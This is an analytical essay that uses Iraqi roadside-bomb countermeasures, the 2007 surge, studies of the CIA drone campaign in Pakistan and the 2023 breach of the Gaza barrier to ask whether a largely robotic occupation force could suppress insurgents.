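American troops in Iraq had armoured vehicles, surveillance aircraft and a budget no opponent could match, yet attacks on them increased for four years. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 and were the acknowledged occupying powers until June 2004, when an Iraqi government took formal charge. American forces stayed until the end of 2011. Insurgents could not hold ground against them, so they relied heavily on roadside bombs, which let a few people attack a patrol without fighting it. The US military responded mostly with technology, and the insurgents then changed their bombs or tactics, and a robotic garrison would face the same kind of contest.

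### Roadside bombs against armour and jammers

Insurgent attacks averaged 24 a day in the second half of 2003, 49 in 2004 and 71 in 2005, based on monthly figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq at a glance*. The number of roadside bombs nearly doubled, from 5,607 in 2004 to 10,953 in 2005. Attacks rose further, from 76 a day in January 2006 to 164 in the spring of 2007, according to Government Executive (2007), a magazine for American officials, although a RAND analysis found that American forces had killed or captured 70,000 insurgents by then. *Murphy's Law* (2008), a post on the military news site StrategyPage, reported that attacks peaked at just over 200 a day that summer and fell to about 70 by February 2008. The table compares these figures with American military deaths from all causes, rounded to the nearest ten.

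| Year | Attacks per day | American deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 24 (July to December) | 490 |
| 2004 | 49 | 850 |
| 2005 | 71 | 850 |
| 2006 | 76 (January) | 820 |
| 2007 | 164 (spring), just over 200 (summer) | 900 |
| 2008 | 70 (February) | 310 |

The American response was slow. By mid-2004 bombs had killed more than 100 American soldiers that year, and the regional commander, General John Abizaid, was asking for creative ideas. The journalist Rick Atkinson (2007) quotes a description of what followed as a "two-year learning curve". Armour helped, but insurgents could build larger bombs. In August 2005 one exploded beneath a 26-ton armoured personnel carrier and killed 14 marines, an attack that opens Atkinson's *You can't armor your way out of this problem*. Marine officers had asked for about 1,200 mine-resistant vehicles in February 2005, but large numbers did not reach Iraq until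 the second half of 2007.

Jammers, which block the radio signals that set off some bombs, took nearly as long to work well. In early 2006, Atkinson writes, radio-controlled bombs still caused more than half of American combat deaths, and officers in Baghdad kept a huge spreadsheet of the frequencies insurgents used. Some early jammers interfered with one another. The Wilson Quarterly repeats a claim that better jammers had made the bombs "relics" in much of Iraq by the summer of 2007. This can be true only of radio-controlled bombs, because Government Executive's military sources counted about 100 roadside bomb attacks a day at the time. The insurgents had switched to bombs that jammers could not stop. Because they needed no budget approval or factory to do this, they could answer a new defence much faster than the Pentagon could field one.

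Even so, the defences saved many lives. War on the Rocks' *How the IED Won* reports that the share of bombs that troops found and cleared rose from 40 per cent early in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan to 60 per cent by the end of 2011. In Iraq, the number of bomb attacks per casualty rose from five to 20. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2011) estimates that insurgents used 48 bombs for each soldier killed in 2006, 49 in 2007 and 79 in 2008. Total American deaths fell by about two thirds between 2007 and 2008. If deaths from bombs fell at the same rate, better protection explains a little under half of the drop, and the use of fewer bombs explains the rest.

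### What the countermeasures cost

Roadside bombs were still the main threat to American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan in 2009, according to *Warfighter Support*, a review by Congress's auditor, the GAO. By then Congress had given over $16 billion to a special agency, the Joint IED Defeat Organization. The GAO counted at least another $1.5 billion spent elsewhere in the Pentagon and $22.7 billion for mine-resistant vehicles, about $40 billion in all. By 2012 the total had passed $65 billion, according to Stars and Stripes.

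The bombs cost far less. Danger Room, a blog on military technology, published Pentagon estimates that the average bomb in Afghanistan cost $1,125 in 2006 and $265 in 2009. At the higher price, the 10,953 roadside bombs of 2005 would have cost about $12 million. The special agency alone was spending over $4 billion a year by 2008, more than 300 times as much. The comparison is rough because the agency worked in both wars and the bomb prices come from Afghanistan, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

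Much of the money may have been wasted. *House Questions Joint IED Success Claims* (2008) describes a congressional review that could not show which of the agency's programmes worked. Two years later, GAO (2010) reported that the agency still had no reliable way to measure whether they did. The agency's own director, General Michael Oates, told the Center for Public Integrity (2011) that the best bomb detectors were dogs, local informants and a trained soldier's eye. An occupier that replaced its foot patrols with machines would no longer have soldiers on the ground to spot bombs, and would probably lose many of its informants too.

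### Whether machines cost an army information

Lyall and Wilson argue in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) that mechanisation makes armies worse at fighting insurgents. They studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 in which rebels used guerrilla tactics and at least 1,000 people died in battle. Great powers won 81 per cent of these wars before the First World War and 40 per cent after it. Other states' success rate fell from 80 to 33 per cent.

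The study measures mechanisation by the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle in a state's whole army the year before the war. It sorts 167 wars since 1918 into four groups by this ratio, from more than 834 soldiers per vehicle to between 11 and 108. Moving from the least to the most mechanised group cuts a government's expected chance of winning by about 50 per cent, after allowing for foreign support to the rebels, terrain and other factors. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from 7 to 89 per cent. States that used more than 25 helicopters won four of 32 wars since 1945, compared with 41 of 103 for the rest. Foreign occupiers also did 59 per cent worse than governments fighting at home.

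"Rage Against the Machines" attributes mechanised armies' poor record against insurgents to "information starvation". Nineteenth-century armies took food and fodder from the people around them, often brutally, and so learned the local language and who held power in each village. A mechanised army brings its fuel and spare parts from home, lives on large bases, and needs many of its soldiers to drive or repair vehicles. It therefore knows little about the population and punishes indiscriminately, which drives people towards the insurgents.

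Lyall and Wilson illustrate this with two American divisions that held neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004.

| | 101st Airborne Division | 4th Infantry Division |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| Inhabitants of its area | 6.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Patrols per day | 200–250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles |
| Arrests per day | 11 | 33 |
| Soldiers killed during the tour | 84 | 34 |

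The patrol figure for the 4th Infantry Division covers a larger task force of 35,000 soldiers. The 101st received no tips from local people in May 2003, about 150 a week by September and 370 a week by the following January. It used them to arrest particular suspects, while an army inspector found that the 4th was rounding up entire villages because its soldiers could not tell who mattered. The 101st faced about five attacks a day, and the 4th had the highest known rate of any American division. But soldiers on foot were easier to kill, and the 101st lost more than twice as many as the 4th. Patrolling with robots could avoid those deaths, but it might also bring in fewer tips. Some of the officers Lyall and Wilson interviewed thought people talked to soldiers on foot partly because those soldiers shared their danger, which a robot cannot do.

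### Criticisms and later tests

The comparison between the two divisions is weaker than it appears in the table. The 4th had to police Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home region, where many of his generals lived, so its area may have been more hostile from the start. Wilson had been the 101st's own chief of plans. The comparison also leaves out the 1st Armored Division, a heavy force that worked closely with the population in Baghdad, and the 82nd Airborne, a light one that did not. The statistical measure has a related problem because it describes a country's whole army and does not account for which units went to the war or how commanders used them.

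Later research has made the case against armour look weaker. In two papers, the American infantry officer Ryan Van Wie and the political scientist Jacob Walden used records of which units served in each Iraqi district. They found that mechanised units caused fewer civilian casualties than troops on foot, perhaps because a crew behind armour has time to check a target before firing. In Ramadi in 2006, where insurgents were attacking nearly 100 times a day, an armoured brigade used its tanks to clear the city. It then set up 12 outposts and sent more of its soldiers out on foot, and violence fell steadily. Van Wie concludes that what commanders do with their forces matters more than how many vehicles they have. On this account, an occupier needs machines to take a town, but it also needs people to keep control of it, at least while insurgents can hide among the inhabitants.

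In *Rage and the Machines*, Mehrl (2023) studied conflicts between 1989 and 2016 and found that more mechanised government forces did not kill more civilians, but the rebels fighting them did. He argues that rebels losing ground on the battlefield turn to coercion to get supplies and stop people from helping the government. If he is right, protecting the occupier's forces can shift some of the danger to the inhabitants, including potential informers.

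All these studies count vehicles rather than sensors. A tank crew in 2003 learned little about the street outside, whereas a robot could record every face and number plate it passed, and software could compare them with phone records. Lyall and Wilson report that tips to the 101st dwindled as its departure approached, because informants did not yet trust the unit that would replace it. An automated garrison would not have to rotate out or lose what it had recorded. Still, a neighbour may know why someone walked down a road, which a camera does not record. The argument about lost information therefore applies to robots most clearly where insurgents avoid phones and look like everyone else.

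### Why violence fell in 2007

On 10 January 2007 President Bush announced about 30,000 additional troops for Iraq, in what became known as the surge. The new commander, General David Petraeus, moved soldiers from large bases into small outposts among the population. Monthly American deaths fell from 126 in May to 23 in December, and monthly civilian deaths fell from more than 1,700 to about 500. Supporters of the surge credit the extra troops and the new methods for the decline.

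A second explanation for the fall in violence is the Sunni Awakening. In late 2006 Sunni tribes in the western province of Anbar, many of whose men had fought the Americans, turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq. The movement spread as the Sons of Iraq, local guard units that the American military paid. A third explanation is that Sunni and Shia militias had already driven each other's communities out of mixed neighbourhoods.

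In *Testing the Surge*, Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro (2012) compared these explanations using 193,264 reported incidents and interviews with 70 American and allied officers. They concluded that violence fell so fast only because the surge and the Awakening reinforced each other. According to their Belfer Center brief, former insurgents told the Americans who the remaining fighters were and where they hid, and American firepower protected the men who had changed sides. Most of the Sons of Iraq joined after April 2007, when there were enough troops nearby to protect them. The pattern of violence gave little reason to accept the third explanation, that the bloodshed had burned itself out.

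Their conclusion has critics. Musings on Iraq's *Critique of “Testing The Surge,” Article Misses Major Factors That Reduced Violence* (2012) argues that they misread the fighting in Baghdad. Small Wars Journal's *Why Did Violence Decline During the US “Surge” in Iraq?* gives more weight to the Shia victory in the civil war and a ceasefire by the Mahdi Army, the largest Shia militia. *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, by the Canadian defence researchers Minkov and Tikuisis, finds that violence had generally peaked before the surge. Others credit raids on insurgent leaders. All 70 of Biddle's interviewees were coalition officers, who had reason to think well of their own campaign. But the combined account explains better than its rivals why attacks dropped sharply just as the Sons of Iraq were growing. Thomas Metz, the general then in charge of the counter-bomb agency, said much the same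 in DVIDS's *Various Factors Reduce Roadside Bomb Attacks, General Says*, crediting tips from the Sons of Iraq for part of the decline.

More tips alone had not reduced attacks. According to Los Angeles Times figures, actionable tips rose from 483 in March 2005 to 3,840 in December, while attacks rose from 45 to 75 a day. The Americans often had too few troops nearby to act on tips or protect informants. An occupier with enough robots could guard its informants' streets without waiting for a president to send another 30,000 soldiers.

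An automated occupation would still need informants. At their height the Sons of Iraq had about 100,000 members, or 3.6 for every 1,000 Iraqis, while the surge added about one US soldier for every 1,000. Paying them roughly $300 a month each cost about $360 million a year, less than a tenth of the counter-bomb agency's budget. Many had been insurgents, so hiring them also reduced the number of enemies, which buying equipment does not do. The cheapest and perhaps most effective countermeasure of the war therefore relied on a large force of collaborators, whom automation is supposed to replace.

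Their loyalty depended on pay, protection and a share of power, but the Iraqi government that took over their contracts gave many of them neither steady wages nor the official jobs it had promised. Although violence had fallen, Iraq Body Count, which keeps a broad tally of civilian deaths, still recorded 25 a day in 2008, the same rate as in the first twenty months after the invasion.

### Cheap drones

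Small commercial drones have since given armed groups another cheap weapon. The Islamic State used them against Iraqi troops in Mosul in 2016 and 2017. By 2025 an al-Qaeda affiliate was using them against army posts in Mali and Burkina Faso. That August, an attack in Colombia destroyed a police helicopter and killed at least twelve officers on a mission to clear coca fields. The Colombian government attributed the attack to a drone.

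Drones also threaten the resources an occupier wants from a territory. In July 2025, a few days of unclaimed drone attacks on oilfields in Iraqi Kurdistan cut the region's output by roughly half. Unlike a roadside bomb, which can only hit a target that passes it, a drone can fly over a fence to reach one. Earlier examples relied on the assumption that an occupier could save money by guarding only the valuable sites and ignoring the people around them. To protect those sites from drones, the occupier would have to watch a much wider area, because the operator may be several kilometres away in a village the occupier has chosen not to govern.

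Governments can adapt too. In Myanmar, resistance groups used cheap drones to help capture many towns from the army in 2023 and 2024. The army then bought large numbers of drones and jammers, many of them from China, and retook several of the towns in 2025. Conscription and Chinese pressure on some of the rebel groups also helped the army, but the case shows that a state with a willing supplier can catch up with insurgents within a couple of years.

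### Whether AI shortens the occupier's response

AI could help both sides notice a new tactic and work out how to counter it. It does less to speed up manufacturing and delivery, which took most of the time for the mine-resistant vehicles. Suppose an occupier needs two months to recognise a new threat, four to design a defence and eighteen to build and deliver it, or 24 in all. Suppose insurgents need two weeks to recognise the new defence, two to devise a way round it and four to carry it out. If AI cuts the first two stages by three quarters for both sides, the occupier's response time falls by less than a fifth, from 24 months to 19.5, while the insurgents' falls by more than a third, from eight weeks to five.

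The result changes if the defence is software. Within a day or two, an occupier could send every machine it owned new jammer settings or a program that recognises a new kind of drone. Its response would then take about six and a half weeks, not much longer than the insurgents' five. The frequency spreadsheet in Baghdad was an early, manual version of this, and AI could probably have kept it up to date with far less labour. A robotic garrison would gain more from such updates than an army of soldiers, who need training as well as equipment.

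The updates would also make the machines alike. Soldiers in different towns had different habits, so a trick that worked on one patrol might fail on the next. If every robot ran the same software, insurgents who found a weakness could exploit it everywhere until the next update, and they could teach others how by video within hours. Hamas similarly used advance knowledge of Israel's remote sensors in 2023.

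Insurgents might have less access to AI, particularly if the occupier controlled the internet and electricity. But they would also need less of it, because they only have to find one weak point while the occupier has to defend all of them. AI seems likely to help the occupier most against attacks that follow a recognisable pattern, and least when insurgents simply change targets, such as from patrols to the power lines that charge the robots.

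## The drone campaign in Pakistan, 2004–18: what killing from a distance achieved

From 2004 to 2018, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used armed drones to kill militants in north-western Pakistan without openly deploying any troops there. These uncrewed aircraft can stay in the air for a day, watch a house or a road, and fire missiles. The United States did not occupy the area or try to govern it. But an occupier also has to find and punish opponents, and the campaign is good evidence of how well machines can do this from a distance.

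Almost all the strikes fell on the Federally Administered Tribal Areas, a mountainous border region of more than 3 million people, divided into seven districts called agencies. Britain had governed the region through local chiefs, a system Pakistan largely kept (Johnston and Sarbahi, *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, 2016). Al-Qaeda's leaders took refuge there after the invasion of Afghanistan. The CIA also attacked the Haqqani network, an ally of the Afghan Taliban, and the Pakistani Taliban, an alliance that about 40 militant leaders formed in 2007 to overthrow Pakistan's government.

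### Strikes and deaths

The CIA carried out its first strike in June 2004 and had carried out only about ten by the end of 2007. The annual number rose to 36 in 2008 and 122 in 2010, then fell to 73 in 2011, 48 in 2012 and 10 in 2015. The table gives death estimates from the New America Foundation, a think tank, as reported in Saeed and Spagat's *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*.

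| President | Strikes | Militants killed | Civilians killed | Unidentified dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush | 48 | 218–326 | 116–137 | 65–77 |
| Obama | 353 | 1,659–2,683 | 129–162 | 146–249 |
| Trump | 13 | 33–62 | 0–4 | 0–2 |

By these estimates, civilians made up between 25 and 29 per cent of the dead under Bush, but only 5 to 7 per cent under Obama. Other counts are higher. *The Wane of Command* (Rigterink, 2020) reports that a widely cited study put the civilian share at 32 per cent for 2004 to 2010, but gives good reasons to doubt all such figures. American officials tended to assume that any dead man of military age was a militant. Militants often sealed off the site and kept witnesses away, while Pakistani media commonly published high civilian counts without evidence. *Ethical and methodological issues in assessing drones’ civilian impacts in Pakistan* (Fair) points out that foreign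 journalists could not legally travel to the area to check.

Counting became harder still once the CIA began "signature strikes", which targeted people because they behaved like militants, even if nobody knew their names. When the dead were unidentified, the count depended on what the person counting assumed about them. Saeed and Spagat cite the view that watching suspects for longer before these strikes spared civilians. *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes* (Mahmood and Jetter, 2019) argues that signature strikes increased the risk to civilians, because any man of military age who seemed to belong to a militant group could become a target.

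### Help from Pakistan

The CIA needed a lot of local help. Some of its drones flew from Shamsi, an air base in south-western Pakistan. President Pervez Musharraf offered the CIA a "flight box" over North Waziristan, one of the seven tribal agencies, and Pakistani intelligence officers supplied targets they knew had carried out attacks inside Pakistan. The government objected in public. According to a leaked American cable from 2008, Prime Minister Yusuf Raza Gilani said he did not mind the strikes if they hit the right people, and added, "We'll protest in the National Assembly and then ignore it." Pakistan withdrew its consent in 2013. The assembly passed a unanimous resolution against the strikes that December, according to the encyclopedia entry *American drone strikes in Pakistan*.

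Help from Pakistani intelligence is central to the political scientist Asfandyar Mir's explanation of the campaign in *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?* (2018). He argues that such campaigns work when the attacker knows in detail the civilian population its targets hide among, and can act on information in the short time before a target moves. In Pakistan, the CIA combined this secret help with intercepted calls and long periods of drone surveillance. It also had armed drones close by and officials with authority to approve strikes quickly. In Yemen, until 2013, the United States had a weak local partner, stricter rules and no constant aerial surveillance of the regions it was targeting. Mir says in *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited* that it struggled there.

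Unlike the CIA, an occupier could build bases inside the territory and seize the population registers without a foreign government's permission. Informants would be harder to replace. In Pakistan, strikes on named individuals reportedly relied on networks of them, and militants killed people they suspected of spying. Johnston and Sarbahi note that drones and phone tracking have made governments less dependent on informants, but the Pakistani campaign used informants as well, so its results can't show how well the technology would have worked alone.

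### Violence in the tribal areas

Johnston and Sarbahi wanted to know whether militants attacked civilians less often in weeks with a drone strike. They compared the seven agencies week by week from January 2007 to September 2011, which gave them 1,729 observations. Their basic model is

*y* = *a* + *h* + *bx*

Here *y* measures attacks in one agency in one week, and *x* is the number of drone strikes there. *a* accounts for lasting differences between agencies, such as terrain, and *h* accounts for anything that affected all of them that week, such as a religious festival. *b* is the effect of a strike. The method assumes that the exact week of a strike is mostly chance, because clouds, a shortage of drones or an absent official could delay it.

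They estimate that a strike lowered the rate of attacks by about five percentage points. An agency suffered 0.88 attacks in an average week and 0.68 in a week with a strike. They also predict that one additional strike would reduce the number of people killed or injured from 2.77 a week to 1.73, although they think this probably overstates what drones could achieve. They found no sign that militants moved their attacks to nearby districts, but they could not establish that these effects lasted beyond the week of the strike.

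A campaign could achieve more than its individual strikes if militants changed their behaviour permanently. Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, tested this by comparing parts of the tribal areas where Pakistan did and did not let American drones fly. They estimate that the programme prevented 9 to 13 attacks and 51 to 86 casualties a month in the affected area, which had suffered about 21 attacks and 100 casualties a month in the year before, so violence fell by roughly half or more.

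The strikes did not kill enough people to explain that decline. By one account, about three quarters of it came from militants' fear of being hit. They stopped using phones, avoided travelling and suspected one another of spying. Surviving mid-level members of al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban told Mir about desertions and a shortage of fighters. Even at the campaign's peak in 2010, each tribal agency averaged only one strike every three weeks. A robotic force might likewise suppress an armed group with little violence, provided the group's members believed it could find them.

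### Killing leaders

By August 2014 the strikes had killed 64 militant leaders, including 38 senior al-Qaeda figures, by the New America Foundation's count. These killings were meant to make the groups decline by depriving them of experienced commanders. Earlier studies disagreed about whether killing or capturing leaders had this effect. Some scholars found that groups that lost their leaders became less deadly and ended sooner. The political scientist Jenna Jordan argued that such groups rarely collapsed, and that religious, large or old ones might even grow stronger. Johnston and Sarbahi object that Jordan studied only groups that had lost a leader, so she could not tell whether they would have fared better if they had kept their leaders.

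Rigterink made a better comparison, between strikes that killed a leader and strikes that missed one. A leader might survive by luck, for example by leaving the house an hour early, so groups whose leaders died should otherwise resemble groups whose leaders escaped. News reports named a leader as the target of 137 strikes, but a Stanford University project that profiles militant groups identified the target as a leader in only 45 of them. Of those 45 strikes, 15 killed the leader.

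In the six months after a miss, groups carried out an average of 7 attacks a month. After a hit, the number of attacks was 48 per cent higher in the second month, 70 per cent higher in the third and 53 per cent higher in the sixth. The differences in the other months were not statistically significant.

Rigterink's explanation is that new leaders struggle to control their followers. Established leaders often restrain violence that would lose the group public support, but a successor has less authority and has to avoid the phone calls and meetings needed to give orders. Consistent with this, groups attacked more civilians after a leader's death, carried out more unclaimed attacks, fought other militants more often and were more likely to split.

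The result depends heavily on how one counts al-Qaeda. Rigterink includes attacks by its branches abroad, because leaders in Pakistan tried to direct them and the United States hoped to weaken them. Of the 1,849 attacks counted this way, al-Qaeda's core organisation and its branch in the Indian subcontinent committed only 44. If only those two are counted, the increase in attacks after leaders' deaths disappears. This is a serious weakness, because six of the 15 successful strikes hit al-Qaeda leaders. A commander's death more plausibly loosened discipline in Waziristan than caused more bombings in Iraq.

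### Attacks in the rest of the country

Two other studies attribute a large share of the violence across Pakistan to drones. Simply comparing strikes and attacks could mislead, because attacks may also cause strikes. Pakistani intelligence might, for example, give the CIA the location of a group that had just bombed a market. To isolate the effect of strikes, both studies use the weather, which can prevent a drone strike but should have little direct effect on a bombing in a distant city.

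In *Gone with the wind*, Mahmood and Jetter (2023) used daily wind conditions to estimate the effect of drone strikes. They attributed to the strikes up to 19 per cent of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan between 2006 and 2016, and more than 3,000 deaths in those attacks. Saeed and Spagat used cloud, rain and the closure of a drone base to estimate that each strike in North Waziristan caused at least one suicide bombing in Pakistan within a month, usually less than 400 kilometres away. They attribute 27 to 33 per cent of all suicide bombings between July 2008 and the end of 2016 to reactions to strikes. Strikes that killed leaders provoked especially large reactions.

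Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"*, reproduced Mahmood and Jetter's results but found that the link between wind and strikes became much weaker once they allowed for differences between years. This objection is important because the number of strikes varied so much from year to year. If windy days do not reliably prevent strikes within a given year, researchers cannot use wind to separate the effect of drones from everything else that changed in Pakistan between 2006 and 2016. Saeed and Spagat found that cloud and rain predicted strikes better than wind did.

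The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Johnston and Sarbahi studied attacks on civilians in and near the tribal areas over a few weeks, while Mir and Moore studied the whole programme's effect on the region where drones flew. Rigterink followed armed groups wherever they operated and compared successful strikes with failed ones, so she did not test whether having drones overhead was better than having none. Strikes could have reduced violence in Waziristan while increasing it elsewhere. Gartzke and Walsh found that strikes encouraged militants to move operations to cities, where it was easier to hide and an American missile was more likely to kill bystanders.

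In 2010 there were about ten drone strikes a month. If each caused one suicide bombing somewhere in Pakistan, the added attacks would roughly cancel the 9 to 13 a month that Mir and Moore think the programme prevented. The evidence for the local decline is stronger than the evidence for such a large increase elsewhere, but a drop in one region does not prove that the country became safer. An occupier that suppressed militants in a border province might similarly face more attacks in its own cities.

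### Whether the strikes created recruits

Many critics expected the strikes to produce new militants by killing civilians. Research on heavier bombing gives good grounds for that fear. In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011), Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas tracked control of individual hamlets and found that American bombing shifted it towards the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. Mahmood and Jetter describe a later study in which Dell and Querubin compared places on either side of a cut-off in the scores American planners used to allocate air strikes. The study found that bombing increased support for the Viet Cong and reduced civic engagement.

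Indiscriminate force does not always increase insurgent attacks. Jason Lyall studied Russian shelling of Chechen villages, which was often close to random. Attacks from shelled villages fell compared with those from similar villages that were not shelled. This is probably the strongest evidence against a general rule that killing civilians produces more attacks. It does not show that Chechens accepted Russian rule, since frightened or displaced people may stop fighting without changing their loyalties.

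Even Rigterink's largely unfavourable study found no increase in attacks after strikes that killed civilians. Mir found no tangible rise in local recruitment, and says that militant groups were wary of new recruits in case they were spies. The political scientist Aqil Shah interviewed residents of North Waziristan, and 71 per cent said that strikes did not create militants, while 8 per cent said they did. Butt (2019) calls Shah's article a welcome change in a heated debate, but Saeed and Spagat point out that Shah's sample leaned towards elders, officials, lawyers and students, whom the Taliban often attacked. *Precise and Popular* (Ansari, 2022) reports support in the north-west for the strikes.

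By contrast, about two thirds of Pakistanis opposed the strikes in a 2014 national survey that left out the tribal areas, and Mahmood and Jetter link strikes to anti-American protests and online searches for extremist material. Neither majority shows whether the strikes helped militants recruit, because a militant group needs only a few thousand recruits from a country of well over 150 million people.

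Differences in how selective the force was may explain the contrast with Vietnam. Bombing there could destroy a whole hamlet, whatever its inhabitants had done. People in Waziristan were usually safer if they kept away from militants, though signature strikes made it less clear what counted as keeping away.

### The Pakistani Taliban after the campaign

Mir's account of the damage to al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban runs to 2014. By then drones had killed two of the Pakistani Taliban's leaders, Baitullah Mehsud in 2009 and Hakimullah Mehsud in 2013, and rivals had fought over the succession both times. In June 2014 the Pakistani army began a major offensive in North Waziristan and retook the towns militants had been using. Many survivors crossed into Afghanistan, where an American drone killed Hakimullah's successor, Mullah Fazlullah, in 2018.

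His successor, Noor Wali Mehsud, brought several breakaway factions back into the group in 2020. The Afghan Taliban's victory the following year gave the group a safer refuge, and attacks in Pakistan rose sharply. In October 2025 a dispute over that refuge led to open fighting between Pakistan and Afghanistan, and the group remained a serious threat in 2026.

The recovery suggests that the drones' effect depended on continued pressure and on militants having nowhere safer to go. It does not prove that the drones had failed, because it took place under very different conditions. Mir says in the Irregular Warfare Podcast's *Leadership Targeting and Drones* (2024) that this kind of warfare is likely to be unending and that governments should think about managing armed groups instead of expecting victory or defeat. An occupier relying on drones would therefore have to budget for them indefinitely.

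### Suppressing a group without governing an area

Johnston and Sarbahi conclude that drones can compensate for a government's lack of physical presence. Their evidence supports this for watching and threatening militants, but the CIA did not try to collect taxes in Waziristan, issue identity papers, run schools or decide who owned a field. Its drones also held no ground. Mir argues that strikes can help restore order only if a local partner then takes control. Pakistan's army did this, but he doubted the Afghan government could.

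That took more than 100,000 Pakistani military personnel, deployed to the tribal areas, whose population had grown to about 4 million. If they were all there at once, there were about 25 of them per 1,000 inhabitants, a higher ratio than in Malaya or Northern Ireland. The drones may have made their work easier, but the area still needed a large garrison.

Ground robots could do some of what drones could not. An armed drone can only kill a suspect or leave him alone, and neither is a suitable way to punish a smuggler or someone without a permit. A robot that could stop a car, search it and hold the driver would let an occupier use milder penalties and take prisoners for questioning. Robots at checkpoints and outside police stations could stay after an offensive to stop militants from returning. Robots could also follow militants into cities where a missile would kill too many bystanders.

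Constant surveillance through cameras and phone records might also show who had moved into a village or which lorries used a road, and software could build a population register where the old one was poor. Taxing people would be harder, because a camera can count a trader's lorries but does not record what he paid for the goods or who lent him the money. The occupier would need honest accounts, or would have to rely on cruder taxes on things it could see, such as vehicles, land and border crossings.

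Too much fear would also shrink an occupier's tax base. Militants threatened by drones stopped travelling, meeting and using phones, and critics of the campaign reported psychological trauma among ordinary residents. Traders and farm workers who could not tell which behaviour looked suspicious might take the same precautions. The CIA benefited when militants stayed at home, but an occupier that wanted revenue would need most people to keep going to work.

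## The Gaza barrier, 7 October 2023: the failure of remote sensors and guns

Israel relied mostly on remote sensors and guns to guard its barrier around the Gaza Strip, which was about 65 kilometres long, and kept few soldiers behind it. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist movement that had governed Gaza since 2007, led an attack that broke through the barrier in more than a hundred places. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 captives.

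### What Israel built

Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers from Gaza in 2005 and guarded the territory from outside. During the 2014 war, Hamas fighters entered Israel through tunnels, and Israel responded by building an underground wall fitted with sensors. It finished the project in December 2021. Ynet's *Israel announces completion of underground Gaza border barrier* describes an above-ground fence more than six metres high, with hundreds of cameras, radars and other sensors. Remote-controlled machine guns on towers covered the approaches.

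Israel Hayom's *Israel completes reality changing Gaza security barrier* (2021) put the barrier's cost at $1.1 billion. The Israeli television channel N12 later estimated the budget at 5 billion shekels, or about $1.5 billion. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, N12 reported that only 122 million shekels, or 2.4 per cent, went on the above-ground fence that the attackers breached.

People still had to aim and fire the guns. Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016) describes a windowless room at the Nahal Oz base, where young women soldiers each watched three screens with five camera views apiece. When someone came too close to the fence, a soldier marked the spot, setting off a siren and sending the location to commanders or troops in the field. Soldiers in the same room could remotely fire a machine gun a couple of miles away.

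On the morning of the attack, 767 soldiers were stationed on the border, according to *The IDF just released its report on Oct. 7*, JTA's digest of findings by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). That was about 12 per kilometre, or 0.4 for every 1,000 people in Gaza, roughly a fiftieth of the ratio in Malaya. The army had moved troops to the West Bank and relied on the barrier to make up for their absence. It also let many soldiers go home at weekends, and 7 October was a Saturday.

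### How the system failed

The military's inquiries, most of which it published in 2025, counted about 5,500 attackers and 114 breaches in the fence, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*. There were about seven attackers for each soldier on the border. Under cover of heavy rocket fire, the attackers used cheap weapons to disable cameras, remote guns and communications towers, then overran the bases from which soldiers ran the system.

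These parts depended on one another, since the cameras needed a link to the control room and the guns needed operators. The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed*, citing early assessments by Israeli officials, reported that many commanders were in a single base. When the attackers captured it, the rest of the army lost much of its information about what was happening. The Nahal Oz control room was visible from Gaza, and only three of the area's five observation balloons were working, according to Israel National News.

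Even so, the cameras detected the attack. Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* describes how a lookout at Nahal Oz spotted the first group before it reached the fence and reported it at 6:31 a.m., two minutes after the rockets began. She and her colleagues kept reporting as attackers approached their base. But the base had only 162 soldiers, about half the weekday number, with 91 of them armed, and one sentry was on guard. Fifty-three soldiers died there, and the first reinforcements arrived at about 1:30 p.m.

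Help was slow to arrive almost everywhere. According to The Jerusalem Post, the first special forces reached parts of the border area at about 8:45 a.m., and the high command did not begin to understand the situation until about 11. In the village of Be'eri, Israeli forces first outnumbered the attackers at about 2:30 p.m., by 230 to 219.

An obstacle protects what is behind it only if help can arrive before attackers get through. As a formula:

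*W* + *D* ≥ *R*

Here *W* is the warning time before attackers reach the obstacle, *D* is the time they take to cross it, and *R* is the time defenders need to respond. A senior officer told N12 that the fence was meant to delay attackers by only 15 minutes. Even with that delay, the earliest reinforcements would have been two hours late, and those at Nahal Oz more than six and a half hours late. A fence that held attackers twice as long would have gained another 15 minutes. A nearby reserve, or troops sent out on a warning the night before, could have made a much bigger difference.

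### Warnings that commanders discounted

Commanders had such warnings. Lookouts' reports of unusual movements near the border had been reaching the headquarters and intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, which was responsible for the area. These officers did not interpret the movements as preparations for an attack. Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) reports that during the night of 6 October, intelligence bodies saw Hamas members activating Israeli SIM cards and making unusual military preparations but did not raise the alarm.

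The army also had a copy of Hamas's invasion plan, which it called "Jericho Wall", but considered it unrealistic. Officers believed that Hamas wanted calm and that the barrier would stop a large ground attack. The wall's apparent success may have made them more confident. DW reports that after a short war in May 2021, the army concluded that the underground section had reduced infiltration to a minimum, but in October 2023 Hamas attacked above ground.

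An expert committee led by the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed the military's inquiries and concluded that the army had gathered enough good information to justify an alert and a significant response, according to Israel National News. More sensors might therefore not have helped.

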